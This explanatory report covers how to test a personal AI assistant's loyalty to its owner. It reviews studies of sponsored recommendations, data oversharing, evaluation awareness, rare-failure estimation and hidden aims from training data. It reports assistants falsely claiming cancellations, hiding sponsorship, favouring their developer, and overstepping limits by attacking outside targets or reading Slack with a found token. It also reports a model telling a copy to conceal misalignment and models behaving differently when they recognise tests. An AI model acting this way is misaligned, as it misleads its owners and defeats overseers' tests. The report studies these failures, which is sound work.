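The assistant must book the cheapest of six options that meets the user's requirements. It must also stay within budget, refuse extras nobody requested, share only the personal details the service needs, and ask before sharing two particular details. Liu ran each of 192 situations in an ordinary version and nine variants that each changed one thing. A run succeeds only if the assistant makes the right booking, follows all the rules and reports truthfully.

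Liu reserved 151 situations for the final test. On these, 17 models with downloadable weights succeeded in 2% to 82% of runs, depending on the model. A simple program that followed the rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question, so the tasks were possible.

Sales tactics on Liu's websites had surprisingly little effect on what the assistants booked. Moving a needlessly expensive option to the top and labelling it "Sponsored" raised the share of runs in which the assistant booked it from 11% to 12%. A scarcity warning with a countdown raised it to 14%. Asking for data worked much better, so a tester who checked only the bookings would have missed most of the websites' influence. When the booking form gained two "recommended" fields, the share of runs in which the assistant sent a detail the service didn't need rose from 2.4% to 58%. Fake reviews that told AI assistants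 to disclose personal details succeeded in 41% of attempts, whereas the assistants volunteered the same details in 0.7% of ordinary runs.

In 22% of ordinary runs, the assistant shared a detail that the user had asked to approve first. The service usually needed the detail, so the harm was small, but the assistant still skipped a question the user wanted. Ana's $300 rule is the same kind of request. Models that asked more unnecessary questions tended to be less faithful, partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves.

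One of Liu's results shows how matched pairs can mislead. Success rose by 10 points when the user added a requirement partway through the task, but by only 2 points when the user repeated the old requirement at the same moment. The new requirement happened to leave only one suitable option on the list, which made the choice easier, so the larger gain doesn't show that the models are good at following changes of mind.

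Liu also had the models cancel subscriptions on sites that responded by offering a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no model accepted one in 1,343 runs. Without that instruction, 168 of another 1,343 runs ended in a discount or a pause, nearly all from three models. Across both versions, 440 runs ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of these the assistant told the user that it had cancelled, so an owner who trusted the message would go on paying.

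### When the provider earns from the choice

Sponsorship has a much larger effect when it comes through the provider's instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests on sponsored products that Cheong and colleagues cite. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that was almost twice as expensive as the alternative. The models' behaviour also varied with how well off the user seemed.

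*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, including two that Wu and colleagues had tested. The researchers told each model that it worked for a flight site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to get to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of runs and Qwen3.5-9B in 81%. When the user asked to book the cheaper airline by name, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one 79% of the time, and in 71% of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

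These rates are far higher than Liu's, which several differences between the tests could explain. Liu's users had stated a rule for choosing, and most of the models were different. Liu also presented the sponsorship as a label on a web page, whereas Maier and colleagues put it in the provider's instructions, which developers train models to rank above other text. If that last difference matters most, her provider's contracts are a greater risk to Ana than an airline's banner.

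A user can sometimes protect herself with a simple request. When Maier and colleagues added a request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. The table works because it puts the two prices side by side. It helps less when every option is bad for the user. In another experiment, the instructions promoted payday lenders and the user described being short of money. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 runs.

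A provider can benefit without any commission. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate.

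To test for bias in grading, the researchers labelled one model's answers as the work of several models. Anthropic's coding agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an Anthropic model's than to those labelled as an OpenAI model's, and OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled as an OpenAI model's on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

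Advertising in real products is growing, though the evidence so far is less alarming than these experiments. According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Readers can at least see which part is the ad. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answer, separate from the text the model writes.

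An assistant that uses outside tools can also receive ads through them. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool services that AI agents can call and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. The true share could be higher, since the researchers couldn't look inside services that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, just 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and even then the label reaches only the model, which may leave it out of what it tells Ana. About two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Many were affiliate links, which pay the service's operator a share of any sale. The ads also changed when a query suggested that the user wanted to buy something.

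This shows that an owner's satisfaction is a poor substitute for a test. *Ads that Talk Back* describes a study in which people used a chatbot built on GPT-4o without knowing that it served ads, and rated it more helpful than the version without ads. None of this is evidence that Muse or Dots favours sellers who pay.

### When the model has preferences of its own

The assistant's advice can diverge from its owner's values even if nobody pays to influence it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of the two to give to. The models' preferences and their advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

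The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low. A user who got a polite refusal could not tell that the model might have answered if the pair of names had been different.

The prompt may have inflated the correlation by telling the models that the user understood the decision was subjective, which could have invited them to apply their own preferences. The effect was much weaker outside advice. When prize money would go to a preferred recipient, two models were less than one percentage point more accurate on reading questions, and one did slightly worse. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with software tools, though they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

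Stated preferences predicted conduct very well here, unlike in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks. Even in those tasks, though, outcomes sometimes affected the quality of the work. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about those experiments, reports that the models produced worse work overall when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as a bioweapon.

So asking still has some use. If Ana's assistant names a favourite airline, the tester has a good idea what to test next, but if it says it has none, the tester should run the same tests anyway. Slama and colleagues' users also said nothing about their own values, so a natural next step would be for Ana to give the assistant a ranked list of her favourite causes and see whether its advice follows her ranking or the model's.

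### Building the test for one owner

A tester working for Ana could start with pairs like these, scoring every recommendation against her dated record:

| What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| An airline starts paying the provider commission | The recommendation stays the same |
| A bank statement in Ana's inbox shows $200,000 instead of $2,000 | The recommendation stays the same while her hour is worth $40 |
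| The booking form asks for her employer and income | The assistant leaves both blank |
| Her recorded value for an hour rises from $40 to $80 | The assistant favours faster flights |
| The best fare rises from $290 to $310 | The assistant asks before buying |

Ana can't run the first pair herself, because she can't edit the provider's instructions and may not know which airlines pay. An auditor would need the provider's cooperation to run it. For most of the others, an outsider could open two accounts, load them with notes and mail that are identical except for the one fact, and send both the same requests. The tester should repeat each request many times and shuffle the order of the flights.

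The tester also has to record more than the final choice, including which flights the assistant left out, what data it sent, what questions it asked, and whether its report matches the receipt. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test for shopping agents that treats the choice of questions as a way to influence a purchase. For example, an assistant could ask Ana about legroom but not price, and then honestly report that the partner airline suits her answers.

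Grading hundreds of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second model, which can produce badly wrong results. Maier and colleagues at first gave their grading model too little room to finish grading, and the measured rate of recommendations for the sponsored flight was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. Later the grader could see the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The measured rate of concealed sponsorship was then 3% instead of roughly 96%, because the word "sponsoring" appeared in reasoning that no user would read. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) has a sensible rule that the grader should judge what the whole reply finally commits to, not isolated words such as "yes" or "sorry". Someone should still read a sample of the replies.

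Invented users make testing easier, but they are simpler than any real owner. The wealthy Alex had capital gains of $847,000 and the poor Alex had wages of $31,400, while most people are in between. Each had ten tidy emails and made a single request. Ana has years of mail, some of it contradictory, and an assistant that has been taking notes for months. Liu's simulated user always answered correctly and never got tired of questions. Fixed lists of flights also leave out sellers who respond to the buyer, such as an airline that raises its fares when it recognises an assistant whose owner can afford them.

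Using a copy of Ana's own account would fix some of this, but the tester would see her mail. It would also be harder to change only one fact. If the tester edits her bank statement to make her look rich, it will no longer match her payslips and her emails about the rent. If the tester changes those too, the two accounts will differ in more than one respect. An inconsistent inbox might also make it easier for the assistant to recognise the test. When Betley and colleagues told models in the prompt that this was an evaluation, the models' bias fell on average.

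## Working out how much a passed test shows

Suppose Ana's tester gives the assistant 300 booking tasks and it handles every one as she would want. An assistant with a low failure rate could easily produce the same record. A calculation can set an upper limit on that rate, as long as the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use.

### What a clean record rules out

If the assistant fails a fraction p of its tasks and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests it is 1%: an assistant that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. (This means that the method sets the limit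 too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being under 1%.)

An assistant that handles mail as well as flights might take 10,000 actions in a year, and a failure rate of 1% would allow 100 failures among them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

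Tests can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 tasks are 30 trips, each reworded ten times, and the assistant treats all ten versions of a trip alike, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to the tests of Dots in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model, and GPT-6 Astra is the model behind Dots. In 151 tasks, misleading notifications encouraged a dot to act without good reason, and OpenAI recorded no misaligned behaviour. That gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate for such tasks. In another test, an attacking program wrote emails meant to trick a dot into leaking information or diverting payments, and all 2,638 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.11%. But they came in 100 chains, with the program repeatedly rewriting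 one email in each, and counting only the chains gives 3%. The right bound is probably somewhere between. It applies only to attacks by that program, not to attacks that a swindler might send Ana.

### Situations unlike any test

The bound covers only the kind of task the tester sampled. Suppose 2% of Ana's real requests are unlike anything in the exam, and nobody knows how the assistant handles them. In the worst case it fails them all, so the overall bound is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. Even 3 million tests of the familiar kind would leave the bound at just over 2%. The tester has to learn something about the unfamiliar requests, or at least arrange for the assistant to stop and ask when it meets one.

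Somebody also has to estimate the 2%. Ana's last 12 months of bookings may be a poor guide if her father falls ill or she changes jobs.

An unfamiliar situation may just be a longer version of a familiar one. OpenAI gave dots sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7% did. If each task had carried the same risk, the figure for the longer sequences would have been about 14%. The difference could be chance, and OpenAI saw no severe violations. But a tester who gave the assistant one task at a time would miss this kind of failure.

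### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Running 3 million test bookings would be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. Rare failures are a problem for language models because the models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

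They use importance sampling as a shortcut. They add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which makes harmful answers more common, and sample from this altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose Ana's assistant leaks her address in one reply out of 10,000, and an altered version does so in one out of 10. If every leaking reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version, each one counts as 1/1,000 of a leak. A tester who draws 500 replies from the altered version sees about 50 leaks and estimates the original's leak rate as 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no leaks in 500 replies from the original.

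In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy, which they tested with 20 leading questions on two models.

They also found that small changes in wording could greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A tester who has bounded the failure rate for one phrasing of "Find me a flight" may therefore know little about the rate for another.

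Estimates for many phrasings can help predict the risk in new ones. If a fraction q of requests is riskier than some threshold, the chance that n new requests include at least one that risky is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, if one in 1,000 of Ana's requests is that risky, her next 1,000 requests have a 63% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues estimated the risks for 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good accuracy.

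Other methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that alters the model's weights, so testers don't have to find an example of the failure first. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Its estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a tester should expect errors of up to a factor of about 16. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion weights.

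*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more likely stages. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the model has reached the stage before. The tester can estimate the probability of each stage from a few hundred samples, then multiply the results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that look more likely to end in failure.

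These methods are promising, but none is ready to certify Ana's assistant. The first two need the model's weights, so only the provider or an auditor it trusts could use them. If the altered model rarely fails in some way that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues studied single replies, but a booking can take dozens of actions on websites that change. And if the requests look like tests, the methods estimate only how the assistant behaves on requests of that kind.

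### An assistant that behaves well only in tests

Ana's tester has been using a dummy payment card. One assistant might always value Ana's time at $40 an hour, while another does so only when it sees a dummy card number and otherwise favours the partner airline. Both would behave identically in the tester's exam.

Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. Let θ stand for an assistant's values. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of action a, where h is the interaction so far and z is any sign that appears more or less often in tests than in use. Two assistants with values θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a testing programme if every set of results D that the programme could produce is equally likely from either assistant, so that P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D).

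His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- An assistant's policy can depend on z.
- There are two assistants with different values that behave identically in the tested situations and differently in some others.

Therefore, no test in the programme can show which of the two assistants the tester has. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the assistant's replies. Both assistants reply with the same probabilities, so every transcript is as likely from one as from the other.

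The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. It still shows that a tester can't solve the problem by repeating the same kind of test, however many times. This limit arises because the tester sees only behaviour, whereas undecidability results limit what a general procedure can work out even when it can read the whole program. The theorem matters in practice only if real models can contain such a policy.

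One of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations uses a simulated grid with deadly lava. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment did. A careful agent always avoided the lava, while a reckless one took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the reckless one 0.008%. In deployment, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48%.

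For the second demonstration, he trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output a "refuse" label when he told it in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when he told it that it was in real use. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the right label for every unseen request. When he reworded the statements about evaluation and real use, it produced the right label only 15.9% of the time, and most of its outputs weren't valid labels. This shows that a language model can easily learn to change its output in response to an obvious cue, but because he trained this behavior in on purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

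The paper also bounds how much an assistant's behaviour can change between tests and use. If what the assistant sees carries I nats of information about whether it is being tested, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I) between tests and use. The limit can also be worked out from how well tests can be told apart from real requests. If the two are mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible guesser, seeing what the assistant sees, would be right 55% of the time, then no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. At 90% accuracy the limit is 80 points, which rules out very little.

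### How far a clean record should lower suspicion

A tester can also calculate how much a clean record should change their mind. Suppose the tester initially sees a 10% chance that Ana's assistant is disloyal but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Assume that such an assistant would recognise 90% of the tests and fail 5% of the rest, and a loyal assistant would never fail.

The suspect assistant then fails 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of tests, so it has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of passing 100 in a row. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after 100 clean tests is

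0.1 × 0.61 ÷ (0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 6.3%.

The ordinary calculation would have bounded the failure rate at 3%, even though this assistant might fail 5% of the time in use. The result depends mostly on how many tests it recognises:

| Share of tests it recognises | Suspicion after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 0.9% | Practically zero |
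| 90% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

At 90%, running 1,000 tests instead of 100 leaves little doubt. This assumes that the assistant has an independent chance of missing the signs of a test each time. If all 1,000 tests use the same dummy card number, it may recognise all of them or none.

Honest mistakes make a clean record weaker evidence of loyalty. If a loyal assistant also failed 0.5% of tests, for instance by misreading a date, both kinds of assistant would be equally likely to produce a clean record, and the suspicion would stay at 10%. The starting figure is also a judgment, since nobody has surveyed how many assistants have such a policy.

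A better test score can be a bad sign. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had some reason to worry, since OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

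### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

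The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced these, and the trend suggests they would score higher. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues extended, models scored up to 0.95 on tasks where they act through software tools, as a personal assistant does.

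A score of 0.89 is less alarming than the 90% in Ana's example. If the scores for tests and for real conversations both followed bell curves with the same spread, a model with that score could recognize about two-thirds of tests while mistaking one real request in ten for a test.

This is hard to measure. Every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the mix of models that produced the "real" transcripts can change the ranking. A set of questions that suits one model can also understate another's score by up to 0.08.

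Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures probably overstate how often the models would notice a test unprompted. A tester can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's measurements of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns. In another 6.5%, its internal activity suggested that it suspected a test, but its output didn't mention one.

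Even the written remarks have become common. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the rate for Astra was 50.6%. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Since Dots run on Astra, this applies to an assistant that people can already buy. Apollo's *Scheming research* also reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen up to May 2026.

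Some testers have withheld results or assessments partly because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* gives strong evaluation awareness as one of the reasons.

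A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

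Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. OpenAI points out that a model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the tester wants it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model may also misbehave because it can tell that nothing is at stake. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the rules didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not say how much this affected its actions. When the rules explicitly prohibited internet access, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs.

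### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model then compared each new ending with the original and mistook the new one for the real one 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

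Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. Part of that gap may be because older models produced the originals. In the replays, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the tests, though recognising tests without mentioning them could still explain some of its advantage.

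With Ana's permission, a provider could do something similar for her. It could restore her mailbox and calendar to their state on the day of an old request, let the assistant use the real booking site, and block the payment at the last moment, so that no dummy card number is needed. The tester should also spread the tests among her ordinary requests, because a person planning a holiday wouldn't request 100 nearly identical trips to Lisbon in one afternoon.

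Even replays of real conversations can contain small signs that they are tests. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the style of the model that wrote the originals still affected how real the conversations looked. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. Rare events are even harder to test realistically. To find out what the assistant would do with a sudden inheritance of $2 million, a tester has to invent the inheritance and the lawyers' letters about it.

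### What behavioural tests can still do

Testing is still useful, as Santos-Grueiro says, and he doesn't claim that a model which passes is deceiving anyone. Tests regularly find faults that matter to someone in Ana's position. In workplace simulations that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With instructions about when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. Unauthorised transactions should be far rarer in ordinary use, but 4.3% is a good reason to keep a separate check on payments.

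The replays also revealed faults. When asked to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications, Astra found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without permission. People who attacked Dots by hand found weaknesses in how Dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions and retested some of the scenarios. Test results can also make a developer less confident. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

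A failed test can be misleading, as the hacking challenges show, but a false alarm usually does Ana less harm than a false pass. If the assistant overspends in a simulation, the tester can make the simulation more realistic and see whether it overspends again.

Clean results are also strong evidence that an assistant is not the kind that fails often whether or not it is being tested, which is probably the most common kind of bad assistant. A misaligned assistant that passes many different tests must be either good at recognising all of them or lucky.

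Caution also forces a two-faced assistant to behave well in much of its real use. With the same bell curves as before, a model that scores 0.89 at telling tests from real use would have to treat about 72% of real requests as tests, and behave well on those too, in order to behave well in 99% of tests. At a score of 0.95, the figure is still 50%. This is a strong argument for realistic tests, because every sign that the tester removes forces a two-faced assistant either to risk exposure or to serve Ana properly more often. Realistic tests give less protection against an assistant that waits for one unmistakable opportunity, such as a transfer too large for anyone to have staged. For that case, Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at the model's internal computations, which may differ between two assistants even when their actions match.

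## Looking for hidden aims in the training data and inside the model

An assistant that favours a partner airline only when Ana's payment card is real has a hidden aim, a tendency it acts on in some situations and doesn't report when asked. If neither the provider's instructions nor the notes in memory mention the airline, the preference must have come from training and must now be in the weights. An auditor with enough access could look for it in the training data or the weights.

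### What developers disclose about the data

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A token is a word or piece of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so reading 10 trillion of them nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 57,000 years. The real text total could be much higher, because "more than 10 trillion" is the top band on an official form. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these forms, points out that GPT-5.5 and a model with only three billion weights fall in the same band.

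The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

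A copyright holder could learn a little from OpenAI's summary. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It describes the sites it crawled only by category, such as legal and government resources, and doesn't identify the companies that supplied private data. It also used text generated by its earlier models and, subject to users' privacy settings, conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool. Ana couldn't learn from this whether any examples favoured one seller, or which answers earned a reward in training.

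*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives GPT-6 Astra's training data summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Meta's Muse Spark gets a C and a D+. Apertus, a Swiss model, gets an A and an A+, so a developer can do much better if it wants to. The lab found 80 summaries but could not find another 46 that it believes the law requires, including one for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found no summaries from the leading developers, so the law has had some effect.

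California has had a similar law since January 2026, but it requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed that must be, as Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains. When the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, Willison found almost nothing of interest in its data documentation. Companies have also become more secretive in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average score fell 17 points in a year, to 41.

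Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that many developers don't know their own training data well enough. Britain's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers and found that many do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contain personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A company that can't tell whether its data include people's addresses is unlikely to know whether they are slanted towards an airline.

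### Why reading the data would not be enough

Even if the auditor could obtain and read all the data, it might not show which aim the model learned. In every example about flights, the partner airline might happen to be both the cheapest and the fastest. A model that learned to pick the best flight would then fit the examples as well as one that learned to pick the partner. Which model the developer gets can depend on things outside the data, such as the random initial weights.

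A model can also learn much more from its training data than the data contain. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then told a bored user to try random expired medicines, gave money-making tips that all involved theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it happens with other training data too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

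As a control, Evans and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared (described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). An auditor who inspected only the code would have judged both datasets the same.

Bad training data doesn't always make a model worse in general. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. It learned to cheat, but on tests unrelated to hacking or grading it was no worse than the ordinary version. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. Someone reading the two sets of examples beforehand probably couldn't have predicted that insecure code would corrupt a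 model generally and that faulty tasks would not. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training sometimes has such broad effects. One clue is that the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's internal state before the narrow training to predict which test questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. Figures like 40.7% are rough, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that measured rates of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

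Traits can even pass through data that seem to have no content. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away any answer that contained anything else, so a person reading the rest would find only numbers. They then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal. In one set-up, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

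The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. With a much smaller add-on, the figure was 1.0% instead of 50.4%. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. As with the two flight-picking models, what the student learned from the data depended on a setting outside it.

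The student's answers also depended on what it read before the question. One student had trained with an opening line that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when that line was present, but in 0.9% when the line identified it as Qwen, its real name. An auditor who tested Ana's assistant with slightly different instructions from the ones it normally receives could miss a preference this strong.

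OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so those models could in principle have passed a trait to it. Nief and colleagues' results suggest the risk is small in the main stage of training, because developers adjust all of a model's weights at that stage. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to pass together, which would make the results of a transfer harder to predict.

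### Tracing behaviour back to examples

An auditor could instead start from something the assistant did, such as an answer it gave, and look for the training examples that caused it, which researchers call data attribution. The exact way to measure one document's effect is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. Since each retraining would take about as much computation as the original training, researchers estimate the effect. They calculate how training on the document would change the weights, and how the weights would have to change to make the answer more likely. The more closely the directions of these two changes match, the higher the document's score, and the method ranks documents by score.

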